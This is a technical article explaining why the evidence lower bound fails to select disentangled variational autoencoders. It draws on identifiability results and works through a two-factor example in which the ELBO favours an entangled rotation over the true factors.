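# Why the evidence lower bound fails as a model-selection criterion for disentangled representations

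## The choice to be made and the quantities involved

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the separate properties that vary across raw data, such as images, and to give each property its own coordinate. Most work uses variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress an observation into a short vector of numbers and reconstruct the observation from it. Training needs no labels, but the result depends heavily on how strongly the network is regularised and on the random seed that sets its initial weights. A practitioner therefore trains many networks and has to pick one. The obvious selection criterion is the evidence lower bound (ELBO) on held-out data, which measures how well a model fits the data.

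In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) ran six methods on seven image data sets. They trained each method at six regularisation strengths, with 50 seeds per strength, which makes 300 models per method and data set. They knew the true properties of every image, so they could grade all of the models. Someone with an unlabelled image collection would have to choose among 300 such models without grades.

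Collecting labels does not always solve the problem. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) point out that labelling takes human time, and that annotators may be inconsistent and may leave out properties that people find hard to identify. The remaining option is to change one coordinate at a time and judge by eye how the reconstructed image changes. Kim and Mnih considered this too slow and too subjective for comparing algorithms, since it means inspecting many images for many seeds.

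In a collection of images that each show one disc on a plain background, the disc's horizontal position, size and colour might vary from image to image. Each of these properties is a factor. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) defines a disentangled representation as one where single latent units (coordinates of the learned vector) respond to changes in single factors and stay relatively unaffected by the others. In a disentangled representation of the discs, one coordinate moves the disc without changing its size or colour. In an entangled one, the first coordinate might move the disc right while enlarging it, and the second might move it right while shrinking it. The entangled pair still contains all the information about position and size, but neither can be read off a single coordinate, so a simple classifier that needs only size must first learn to separate it from position.

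### The model and its bound

A latent variable model generates an observation x by drawing hidden variables z from a prior distribution p(z), then drawing x from p(x|z). For the discs, z could hold three numbers. The probability that the model gives to an image is the integral of p(x|z)p(z) over all z, which cannot be computed exactly when a neural network defines p(x|z). For the same reason, we cannot exactly compute the posterior p(z|x), which describes how likely different latents are to have produced a given image.

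*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which uses two networks. The decoder supplies p(x|z), and the encoder supplies q(z|x), an approximation to the posterior p(z|x). This approximation is usually a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each coordinate of z and no correlations between coordinates. The prior p(z) is usually a standard Gaussian. After training, practitioners normally use the encoder's mean as the representation of x.

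The bound follows from a short derivation, here as in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019). Since log p(x) does not depend on z, averaging it over q(z|x) changes nothing. Bayes' rule then replaces p(x) with p(x,z)/p(z|x), and multiplying and dividing by q(z|x) splits the result in two:

$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{p(z|x)}\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z|x)}\right]}_{\text{ELBO}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)}_{\text{variational gap}}$$

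KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another; it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The ELBO therefore never exceeds log p(x). The name "variational gap" for the difference comes from *Decision-Making with Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2020). Writing p(x,z) as p(x|z)p(z) gives the form that people actually compute:

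$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first part of the evidence lower bound is the reconstruction term, which is high when latents drawn from the encoder let the decoder reproduce x. The second is the KL term, which measures the divergence of q(z|x) from the prior and has a simple formula for Gaussians. It is easy to confuse with the gap between the bound and the log evidence, which is also a divergence of q(z|x), but from the true posterior. In a neural model, this gap generally can't be computed.

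As a one-dimensional example, let z be a standard Gaussian and let x be z plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Then x has variance 2, and the log-likelihood at x = 0 is −1.266 nats (natural-log units). The true posterior at x = 0 is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/2. An encoder that returns this posterior has a reconstruction term of −1.169 and a KL term of 0.097, so its ELBO is −1.266, equal to the log-likelihood. An encoder that ignores the data and returns the prior has a KL term of zero and a reconstruction term of −1.419, so its ELBO is −1.419. The decoder and the likelihood are the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.153 nats comes entirely from the gap between the second encoder's ELBO and the log-likelihood.

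### Training objectives and the score for comparison

Methods for disentanglement add pressure to the ELBO during training. The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues puts a weight on the KL term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

When β = 1, the β-VAE objective is the same as the ordinary VAE objective. Higgins and colleagues derive it from a constrained problem, in which the model must reconstruct as well as possible while the KL term stays under a limit, and β is the multiplier that enforces the limit. They expected values of β above 1 to push the encoder towards the prior, whose coordinates are independent, and so towards representing factors separately.

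The weight β acts on several things at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the KL term, averaged over the data, is a sum of three quantities: the mutual information between the data and the latents, the dependence among the latent coordinates, and the distance of each single coordinate from its prior. The dependence among coordinates has the name total correlation. Penalising the mutual information more heavily costs reconstruction quality, and Kim and Mnih argued that disentanglement might not need it. Both groups therefore penalise only the total correlation:

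$$\text{ELBO} - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

Here q(z) is the encoder's output distribution pooled over the data set. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE estimates the penalty with an auxiliary classifier, while the β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues estimates it from minibatches. The ELBO already contains the total correlation once, and β includes that term, so a β-TCVAE with weight β matches γ = β − 1 in the formula above.

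A third kind of penalty applies to data with a time order. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, give the example of a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball, where the observer sees only camera images and the commands sent to the robot. Each object's position depends on few other things: nothing moves the tree, and the commands act directly on the robot alone. Their model learns the latents together with a graph, whose edges record which past latents ($\hat G^z$) and which actions ($\hat G^a$) influence each latent, and training charges a price per edge:

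$$\text{ELBO} - \alpha_z\,\|\hat G^z\|_0 - \alpha_a\,\|\hat G^a\|_0$$

The double bars with subscript 0 count the graph's edges. The KL term in this ELBO compares the encoder with a learned model of how the latents evolve, rather than with a fixed prior. Under conditions that Lachapelle and colleagues specify, entangled latents need a denser graph than disentangled ones, so preferring fewer edges rules out the entangled solutions.

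In all three formulas the weight (β, γ or α) sets the regularisation strength, so the values of the training objective can't be usefully compared across a grid of models. Suppose a trained model has an average reconstruction term of −60 nats and a KL term of 20, which gives an ELBO of −80. The β-VAE objective for the same model is −140 at β = 4 and −380 at β = 16, so ranking models by their own training objectives would mostly sort them by weight. It makes more sense to train each model with its penalty, then drop the penalty and compute the plain ELBO, with weight 1 on the KL term, for every model on the same held-out data. From here on, "selecting by the ELBO" means this procedure.

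Researchers differ in practice on whether to select models by the ELBO. Higgins and colleagues warned in 2017 that the log-likelihood is a poor measure of disentanglement in β-VAEs, because a stronger constraint on the latents loses image detail. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) rules out choosing hyperparameters by validation fit alone, on the ground that fit and disentanglement usually trade off. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) takes the same position for models trained on the internal activations of language models. Yet *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) chooses its sparsity weight by the ELBO, on the ground that too sparse a graph spoils reconstruction and too dense a graph inflates the KL term, so the best ELBO should lie in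 between. This is reasonable, but in the accompanying example the ELBO ruled out only the excessive weight of 0.05, which scored worst, while a weight of 0.01 did only as well as no penalty. The reason to prefer 0.01 to zero was that its graph had fewer edges.

### When a learned model counts as the true one

Whether a score picks well depends on what counts as a good pick, and for that the informal definition of disentanglement is too loose. Lachapelle and colleagues compare a learned model with the model that really generated the data. Write f for the true decoder without its noise and $\hat f$ for the learned one, both invertible, so that $f^{-1}(x)$ is the true latent vector behind x. The two models are linearly equivalent if their decoders can produce the same set of noise-free observations (the data manifold) and if, for every x in that set,

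$$\mathbf{T}(f^{-1}(x)) = L\,\mathbf{T}(\hat f^{-1}(x)) + b$$

for some invertible matrix L and vector b. **T** is a fixed function, applied to each coordinate separately, that comes from the assumed distribution of the latents. For Gaussian latents with fixed variance it leaves them unchanged, and the condition reduces to an affine map between the two sets of latents. The full definition also requires the rules by which past latents and actions shape the present ones to match under the same L.

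Linear equivalence still allows L to mix all the factors. Permutation equivalence, in the simple form given by Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022) in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, requires L to be a permutation matrix times an invertible diagonal matrix, and the learned graph to equal the true graph after the same relabelling. In the Gaussian case, each learned coordinate is then one true factor, up to scale and shift. A learned model is disentangled when it is permutation-equivalent to the true model. Order, units and sign are free because no data could determine whether position comes first or whether it increases to the left.

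A model class is identifiable up to one of these equivalences if any two of its members with the same data distribution are equivalent in that sense. Identifiability requires assumptions. Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without restrictions on both the models and the data.

Each equivalence has a matching measurement. For linear equivalence one fits a linear regression that predicts the true factors from the learned latents and reports R², the share of the factors' variance that it explains. For permutation equivalence one computes the correlation $C_{ij}$ between every true factor i and every learned coordinate j, and looks for the one-to-one matching π with the highest average:

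$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} |C_{i,\pi(i)}|$$

This is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), where d is the number of factors. It can differ from R² even with only two factors. Let a disc's position s₁ and size s₂ be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Model A learns the coordinates 1 − 2s₂ and 3s₁. Model B learns (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Linear regression recovers both factors perfectly from either model, so R² is 1 for both. The MCC is 1 for A. For B, every correlation has absolute value 1/√2, so the MCC is about 0.71, even though each coordinate mixes the two factors equally. No rotation of two such factors gives a lower value, so an MCC of 0.7 is not necessarily a partial success.

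The same split appeared in experiments on simulated data with ten latents, where most of the competing methods that Lachapelle and colleagues tested had a high R² and a low MCC. The MCC is also stricter than the informal definition. A coordinate equal to s₁³ responds to position alone, but its correlation with s₁ is only about 0.77.

A practitioner with unlabelled images can't compute either number, because the regression needs the true factors as its targets and every entry of C involves a true factor. Replacing the true factors with a second trained model's latents measures only how closely the two models agree, an idea that unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR) builds on.

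The image literature mostly uses other scores, which also need the factors:

- The FactorVAE score, from Kim and Mnih, holds one factor fixed while the others vary, finds the latent coordinate that varies least relative to its usual spread, and measures how reliably that coordinate reveals which factor stayed fixed.
- The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen and colleagues, takes for each factor the difference between the most informative coordinate and the runner-up, divides it by the factor's entropy, and averages over factors.
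- DCI disentanglement, from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, trains predictors of the factors from the latents and checks whether each coordinate matters for only one factor.

Model B would get a MIG of zero because its two coordinates are equally informative about each factor. Such scores can also miss flaws in a representation. Kim and Mnih designed their score after finding a β-VAE that ignored the orientation of the shapes in its images and still reached 100% on the earlier score of Higgins and colleagues.

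If a data set has labels, one could tune on a disentanglement score computed from them. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) argues that doing so biases any comparison of unsupervised methods, and that reporting the best regularization strength and seed after the fact proves only that a good model exists, without giving the next user a way to find one.

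### Choosing a setting and choosing a run

"Picking a model" can mean choosing a setting, which is a method and a regularisation strength, or choosing a single trained run. The natural procedure for choosing a setting is to average the score over all seeds at each strength, keep the strength with the best average, and accept any run trained with it. A single run is instead chosen from the whole pool by its own score.

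Good settings don't guarantee a well-disentangled model, because the random seed also has a large effect. On Cars3D, a data set of car images, Locatello and colleagues compared the FactorVAE scores of 50 runs at each of six regularization strengths. In many cases, a good run at a bad strength scored higher than a bad run at a good strength. They also measured how well the settings predicted disentanglement scores. The training objective alone explained 37% of the variance on average, and the objective and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed, which no method for choosing settings can control.

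Some sources of guidance can help only with choosing the penalty strength. For example, a strength that worked on a labelled data set can carry over to an unlabelled one, but it does not show which of the new seeds turned out well. The ELBO can be used to compare both strengths and seeds, because every trained model has its own value. Locatello and colleagues name this as the attraction of unsupervised scores in general. The ELBO therefore has to work for two separate comparisons. Across strengths, its value changes with the penalty itself. Among runs at one strength, the penalty is the same, so the ELBO is useful only if differences in its value reflect differences in disentanglement.

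## Checking whether likelihood can separate the candidates

The held-out ELBO is the log-likelihood minus the variational gap, so we first consider the log-likelihood alone. Even if a practitioner could compute log p(x) exactly for every trained model on unlimited held-out data, the best score would not identify a disentangled model. Every disentangled model has entangled counterparts with exactly the same likelihood, unless some assumption about the model class or the data rules them out.

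### What a good fit guarantees

For some purposes, selecting by the ELBO has a firm justification. Chérief-Abdellatif (2018), in *Consistency of ELBO maximization for model selection*, considers a list of statistical models with index K, for example Gaussian mixtures with K components. Each model has a prior over its parameters and a variational approximation to the posterior over them. The rule is to pick the K with the highest ELBO, after subtracting log(1/π_K), where π_K is the prior weight on model K. If model K₀ contains the true distribution, the expected divergence between the selected model's distribution and the true one is at most

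$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,r_n + \frac{\log(1/\pi_{K_0})}{n(1-\alpha)}$$

Here n is the number of observations, r_n is the rate of convergence one would get if K₀ were known, and α is the power, between 0 and 1, to which the likelihood is raised. Both terms go to zero as n grows.

The bound holds even if the rule picks the wrong K. Chérief-Abdellatif states that the target is the distribution of the data, and that finding K₀ would need stronger identifiability assumptions. The worked example is probabilistic principal component analysis, where x is a matrix W times Gaussian latents, plus noise. The theorem covers the distribution of x but not the principal axes, which are the columns of W. The distribution cannot determine these axes because it depends on W only through WWᵀ, and for any rotation U the matrix WU gives the same product.

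*Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation* (Zhang and Yang, 2023) comes closer to a guarantee of choosing the right model. It shows that with enough data the ELBO tends to select the same model as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC is the maximised log-likelihood minus half the number of parameters times the log of the sample size, and its probability of selecting the true model approaches one as the sample grows. But a "model" here is a whole parametric family. A disentangled decoder and a rotated copy of it are two parameter settings within one family, so choosing the right family does not determine which of the two a training run has found.

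Neither theorem applies directly to a VAE. Both concern an ELBO that averages over the model's parameters as well as any latents, and this averaging penalizes superfluous parameters. The held-out ELBO of a VAE averages only over z, with the decoder's weights held fixed.

### Changing the latents without changing the data

The reason for the ties is a short calculation. Take a model with prior p(z) and decoder f, and let v be any smooth invertible map of the latent space. Define new latents $\tilde z = v(z)$, give them the distribution $\tilde p$ that they inherit from z, and let the new decoder undo the map before decoding: $\tilde f = f \circ v^{-1}$. Substituting $\tilde z = v(z)$ in the integral gives

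$$\tilde p(x) = \int p\big(x \,|\, \tilde f(\tilde z)\big)\,\tilde p(\tilde z)\,d\tilde z = \int p\big(x \,|\, f(v^{-1}(v(z)))\big)\,p(z)\,dz = \int p\big(x \,|\, f(z)\big)\,p(z)\,dz = p(x)$$

The two models assign the same likelihood to every x, so no amount of held-out data can separate them. This argument requires only that the model class allow the new prior and the new decoder. If the prior is flexible and learned, almost any v meets this requirement. If the prior is a fixed standard Gaussian, v must map that Gaussian to itself, as every rotation does.

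*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* proves that two models that add Gaussian noise of known variance to f(z) have the same data distribution exactly when a map of this kind connects them. So whether likelihood can identify the factors depends on which maps v the model class allows.

When the decoder is unrestricted, the problem that rotations cause for Gaussian priors also arises for other priors. Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues, which underlies the impossibility result mentioned earlier, applies to any prior with a density over two or more independent latents. For every such prior, there are infinitely many invertible maps v such that v(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of v(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere.

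The proof builds these maps explicitly. First, it replaces each coordinate with its cumulative probability, which gives independent variables uniform between 0 and 1. The inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function then turns these into independent standard Gaussians. An orthogonal matrix with no zero entries mixes the Gaussians without changing their joint distribution. Finally, inverting the first two steps returns the result to the original prior. Locatello and colleagues use the matrix A = I − 2hhᵀ, where h is a unit vector with first entry √α and equal remaining entries. Each α between 0 and 0.5 gives a different map.

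With two latents and α ≈ 0.146, the matrix mixes both Gaussians equally. Suppose a disc's position and size are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A disc with both at 0.5 has new coordinates (0.5, 0.5). If the disc moves to position 0.9 and keeps its size, its Gaussian values change from (0, 0) to (1.28, 0). The matrix maps (1.28, 0) to (0.91, −0.91), so the new coordinates become about (0.82, 0.18). Both coordinates have changed, although only the position did. Yet over the whole data set the new coordinates are independent and uniform, just as position and size are.

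A method that is given only x therefore cannot be right in every case. If its representation is disentangled with respect to one generative model, it is entangled with respect to another that produces the same images. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the method has to favour certain solutions, and that those solutions have to match the data. They leave open that the task is feasible in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit.

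The theorem has a forerunner in independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent sources from their mixtures. In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that this problem has no unique solution when the mixing is nonlinear. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains, they constructed, for any two random variables x₁ and x₂, a function g(x₁, x₂) that is independent of x₁. The probability that the second variable falls below x₂, given the value of x₁, is such a function, because it is uniformly distributed whatever the value of x₁. One could therefore call the brightness of a single pixel a source and still find a second source independent of it. Locatello and colleagues add an explicit construction in which all the latents are entangled with each other.

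### From equal distributions to a linear map

Data often include an observed variable a alongside x, such as the commands in the earlier robot example, and a can rule out most of the maps v. Khemakhem and colleagues proved this in 2020 for a VAE variant called iVAE, and Lachapelle and colleagues extended the theorem. They assume a smooth invertible decoder with Gaussian noise, and latents that are independent of each other given a and the past. The latents' distributions must belong to the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian. The remaining condition, sufficient variability, is that a and the past change the distribution of the latents in enough different ways. For two Gaussian latents with variance 1, this means the possible values of their mean μ do not all lie on one line.

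Under these conditions, two models with the same p(x|a) for every a must be linearly equivalent. The argument is easy to follow for Gaussian latents with variance 1 and no dependence on the past. Because both models add the same Gaussian noise, equal distributions of x imply equal distributions of the noise-free observations. The learned latents are therefore v(z) for some smooth invertible v, and the change-of-variables formula gives, for every a,

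$$\log p(z|a) = \log \hat p(v(z)|a) + \log|\det Dv(z)|$$

where Dv is the matrix of partial derivatives of v. Now write the same equation for a reference value a₀ and subtract it. The determinant does not depend on a, so it cancels, and so do the squared terms of the Gaussian densities. This leaves

$$z^\top\big(\mu(a)-\mu(a_0)\big) = v(z)^\top\big(\hat\mu(a)-\hat\mu(a_0)\big) + \text{const}$$

where the constant does not depend on z. With two latents, two values of a whose mean differences point in different directions give two linear equations, and solving them shows that z is an affine function of v(z).

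Although the theorem implies that models with equal distributions are linearly equivalent, linearly equivalent models need not fit equally well. If z has covariance I given a, then Mz has covariance MMᵀ. A model whose latents are independent with variance 1 can represent this only if MMᵀ = I, which restricts M to rotations and reflections. The freedom to rotate remains when the latents have different variances, as long as those variances stay constant, because one can rescale the latents to variance 1 and then rotate them. Shifts make no difference either, since the learned mean compensates for them.

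In this setting, exact likelihood thus reduces the possible maps from all smooth ones to rotations and reflections, but it cannot determine the angle. Khemakhem and colleagues had themselves named Gaussian latents with fixed variance as a counterexample to full identification. To get from linear to permutation equivalence, Lachapelle and colleagues add a requirement unrelated to fit, that the learned graph have no more edges than the true one. They also need the latents to respond to actions and to past latents in sufficiently varied ways, and the true graph to single out every factor. The graph singles out a factor if, for instance, that factor is the only one affected by both of two actions.

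Even linear equivalence requires training to reproduce the true distribution exactly. According to Lachapelle and colleagues, this takes a decoder and latent model flexible enough to represent the true process, an encoder flexible enough to represent the true posterior, plenty of data, and an optimiser that finds the global optimum.

### A two-factor example

A small linear model shows all of this in numbers. Let z₁ and z₂ be a disc's position and size, and let two actions a₁ and a₂ influence them. The actions are independent and uniform between −2 and 2, and each factor responds to one action through a sine, as in one of the simulated data sets of Lachapelle and colleagues:

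$$z\,|\,a \sim \mathcal N(\mu(a), I), \qquad \mu(a) = (\sin a_1, \sin a_2)$$

$$x = Wz + \text{noise}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 3\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

The noise is Gaussian and independent across measurements, with variance 1. Many matrices W have this product. For one of them, x consists of five measurements. The first three each equal z₁ + z₂ plus noise, the fourth equals z₁ plus noise, and the fifth equals z₂ plus noise. The columns of W are then (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1). Each has squared length 4, and their inner product is 3.

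Now rotate the latents by 45 degrees:

$$r_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

The decoder that undoes the rotation sets the first three measurements to √2 r₁, the fourth to (r₁ − r₂)/√2 and the fifth to (r₁ + r₂)/√2. Given the actions, r₁ and r₂ are again independent Gaussians with variance 1, so the rotated model belongs to the same class as the true one. In both models, x given a is Gaussian with mean Wμ(a) and covariance WWᵀ + I. For example, given a, the first measurement has variance 3, the fourth has variance 2, and the last two are uncorrelated under both decoders.

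The two models differ in their action graphs. The means of the rotated latents are (sin a₁ + sin a₂)/√2 and (sin a₂ − sin a₁)/√2, so each depends on both actions.

| | True latents | Rotated latents |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood at x = 0, a = (0, 0) | −5.981 nats | −5.981 nats |
| Edges in the action graph | 2 | 4 |
| R² with the true factors | 1 | 1 |
| MCC with the true factors | 1 | 0.71 |
| Squared lengths of the decoder's columns | 4 and 4 | 7 and 1 |
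| Inner product of the decoder's columns | 3 | 0 |

R² and the MCC here compare the latents themselves, not noisy estimates of them from x. The MCC is 1/√2, as for model B earlier, because the two factors again have equal variance. The last two rows affect the variational gap but not the likelihood.

Rotating by an angle θ gives an MCC equal to the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|, but leaves the likelihood unchanged. If training runs without a sparsity penalty ended up at uniformly random angles, their average MCC would be about 0.90. Picking a run by its exact likelihood would do no better than that average, since all the runs would tie.

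Other linear mixtures do lower the likelihood. The pair z₁ and z₁ + z₂ also has an R² of 1, but the two are correlated given the actions, so a model with independent latents cannot represent their joint distribution. If a model gives these latents the correct means but treats them as independent with unit variance, it predicts a variance of 3 for the fifth measurement, while the variance in the data is 2. Over all five measurements, the mismatch lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.25 nats per observation, which a modest held-out set would be enough to detect.

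### Tuning a sparsity penalty by likelihood

Suppose we fit this example with a penalty α per edge of the action graph, over a range of values. At α = 0, the learned graph generally has all four edges, and the latents can be at any angle. Over some intermediate range of α, the graph has the right two edges and the latents are disentangled. As α grows further, the graph starts to lose edges that are needed to fit the data.

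Likelihood detects the last of these stages. A model with a single edge can only represent the effect of the other action as noise. Even with the best possible decoder, its log-likelihood is about 0.17 nats per observation below the true model's, and a model with no edges is about 0.34 nats below. More generally, the first part of Lachapelle and colleagues' sparsity theorem shows that, under their variability conditions, the graph of any model that fits exactly contains the true graph, up to relabelling.

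Likelihood can't distinguish the two-edge model from the four-edge model in this example. A four-edge model can reproduce any two-edge model by setting the superfluous effects to zero, so its best fit is at least as good, and here the best fits are equal. Exact likelihood can therefore rule out penalties that are too large, but it can't favor the right penalty over no penalty. During training, the penalty favored models with fewer edges, but the usual scoring procedure drops it before comparing models.

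With finite data, held-out likelihood slightly favours sparser graphs because unnecessary parameters add estimation error. In regular parametric models with n training examples, each superfluous parameter lowers the held-out log-likelihood by about 1/(2n) nats per observation. With a million training examples, the size of the simulated data sets of Lachapelle and colleagues, a thousand superfluous parameters would lower it by 0.0005 nats, compared with 0.17 nats for a missing edge. The effect also does not distinguish between the angles available to four-edge models.

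One could instead use edge count to choose among the models that tie for the best fit, taking the one with the sparsest graph. This works in the two-factor example, which meets the conditions of the sparsity theorem, but it can select the wrong model when those conditions fail. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* gives a case with linear dynamics, in which the latents' mean is a symmetric matrix times the previous latents, plus an action that affects only the first latent. Rotating the latents into the matrix's eigenvector basis leaves the likelihood unchanged. Each latent then depends only on its own past, though the action may now affect all of them. With ten latents and a fully dense matrix, the true graph has 101 edges and the rotated one has at most 20, so the sparsest of the tied models would be entangled.

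### When likelihood does identify the factors

Likelihood identifies the factors when the assumptions rule out every entangling map v. The oldest case is linear ICA. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes how rotations make linear Gaussian factor models unidentifiable and how non-Gaussian latents restore identifiability. For example, two independent uniform latents fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where the second coordinate must be zero when the first is at its maximum. The rotated coordinates are dependent, so a linear model that treats them as independent latents fits the data worse. In general, identifiability requires that at most one latent be Gaussian.

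This argument needs the decoder to be linear. The map of Theorem 1 turns independent uniform latents into other independent uniform latents, and a nonlinear decoder can undo it. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* notes that non-Gaussianity doesn't help in this case. A typical VAE has a neural decoder and a Gaussian prior, so it lacks both the linearity and the non-Gaussianity that make linear ICA work.

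Latent variances that change with an observed variable can also fix the axes. Suppose two latents both have variance 1 in one environment, and variances 4 and 1 in another. A 45-degree rotation cannot be detected in the first environment. In the second, the rotated latents each have variance 2.5 and their covariance has magnitude 1.5, which a model with independent latents cannot match. The theorems of Khemakhem and colleagues cover this case. If the observed variable changes both the means and the variances of Gaussian latents in enough independent ways, equal distributions imply permutation equivalence. For two latents, this requires at least five suitably different values of the observed variable. Lachapelle and colleagues consider such assumptions less plausible for a scene like the one with the tree, the robot and the ball, where an action mainly changes an object's expected position.

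The third option is to restrict the decoder. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require that different latents change the observation in orthogonal directions. At every point, the columns of the decoder's matrix of partial derivatives must be at right angles to each other:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}^{\!\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

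They prove that the factors are then identifiable up to order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each coordinate. The proof also assumes that every decoder in the class is invertible and real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. When two decoders in the class differ by a change of latents, any variation in the rotation between their sets of directions must show up when one latent moves alone, not only when several move together. Finally, the latents must either be independent, with at most one Gaussian, or lie in a bounded region in which every combination of factor values can occur.

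The second of these conditions allows dependent factors. Simon and colleagues illustrate it with the position of a ball on a field. Cartesian and polar coordinates both meet the orthogonality requirement. On a rectangular field, though, every x can occur with every y, while the possible distances from a corner depend on the direction. The second condition therefore selects Cartesian coordinates.

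Simon and colleagues present this as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. It does not contradict Theorem 1, which places no restriction on the decoder. These assumptions exclude the entangled models that the theorem constructs.

Their experiments also tested exact likelihood, using normalizing flows, which are invertible networks whose likelihood can be computed without a bound. They trained 720 models on simulated data with three, six or nine factors, with 30 runs per configuration and an orthogonality penalty in half of the configurations. The unconstrained models consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with the penalty had much higher MCCs and often came close to full recovery. All the models fitted the data about equally well, so ranking them by likelihood would not have separated the two groups.

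Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as part of what it means to be a distinct factor, but comparing likelihoods cannot settle whether that definition holds for real factors. It fails in the two-factor example. The true decoder's columns have an inner product of 3, so a class restricted to orthogonal columns excludes the true model. The class does contain the model rotated by 45 degrees, which fits the data perfectly, and no other angle between 0 and 90 degrees gives orthogonal columns. Maximum likelihood within that class would therefore always select the fully entangled model.

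## Working out what the variational gap rewards

In the two-factor example, the true model and its 45-degree rotation have the same likelihood, but their ELBOs can differ because the variational gap depends on the direction of the latent axes. A standard encoder allows no correlations between the coordinates of z. If the true posterior has correlated coordinates, no such encoder can match it, and the ELBO stays below the log-likelihood however long training runs. Rotating the latents can remove or create such correlations.

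### The smallest possible gap

For a linear decoder, the gap has an exact formula. Let x = Wz plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and let the latents be independent Gaussians with variance 1 before x is known. The posterior over z is then also Gaussian. Its precision matrix, which is the inverse of its covariance, is

$$\Lambda = I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}W^\top W$$

The identity term in Λ comes from the prior, and the other term comes from the measurements. An off-diagonal entry of Λ is nonzero when two columns of W overlap, which means that two latents change the measurements in partly the same direction. Λ does not depend on x or the prior mean, so the actions in the two-factor example do not affect it.

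Suppose the encoder returns a mean m and separate variances d₁, …, d_k, while the true posterior has mean m*. The formula for the KL divergence between two Gaussians gives

$$\text{gap} = \tfrac12\Big[\sum_i \Lambda_{ii}d_i - k - \sum_i \log d_i - \log\det\Lambda + (m-m^*)^\top\Lambda(m-m^*)\Big]$$

A flexible encoder can set m = m*, which removes the last term. Setting the derivative with respect to each variance to zero gives $d_i = 1/\Lambda_{ii}$. The first sum then equals k, and what remains is

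$$\text{smallest gap} = \tfrac12\Big(\sum_i \log\Lambda_{ii} - \log\det\Lambda\Big)$$

By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of a positive definite matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries, with equality only if the matrix is diagonal. The smallest gap is therefore zero exactly when WᵀW is diagonal, that is, when the decoder's columns are orthogonal. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) derives an equivalent expression.

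### Two examples with opposite answers

In the two-factor example, σ² is 1 and WᵀW has 4s on the diagonal and 3s off it. At the true factors, Λ has 5s on the diagonal and 3s off it. Its diagonal product is 25 and its determinant is 16, so the gap is ½ ln(25/16), or about 0.223 nats. The gap arises because three of the five measurements record only the sum of position and size. A higher estimate of position therefore means a lower estimate of size, and the posterior correlation is −0.6. The best diagonal encoder cannot represent this correlation and gives each factor a variance of 1/5, although the true posterior variance is 5/16.

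After the 45-degree rotation, Λ becomes diag(8, 2) and the gap is zero. At x = 0 and a = (0, 0), the ELBO is −6.204 for the true model and −5.981 for the rotated one. The rotated model has both a higher reconstruction term (−5.282 against −5.395) and a lower KL term (0.699 against 0.809). The ELBO difference of 0.223 nats is the same for every observation, so a modest held-out set would reveal it. It is also larger than the 0.17 nats of likelihood that a model loses when its graph lacks a necessary edge.

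Intermediate angles follow the same pattern. If θ is the rotation away from the true factors, the gap is

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{25 - 9\sin^2 2\theta}{16}$$

The variational gap is largest at the true factors and falls steadily up to a rotation of 45 degrees. The MCC falls over the same range, so ranking these models by the ELBO exactly reverses their ranking by MCC.

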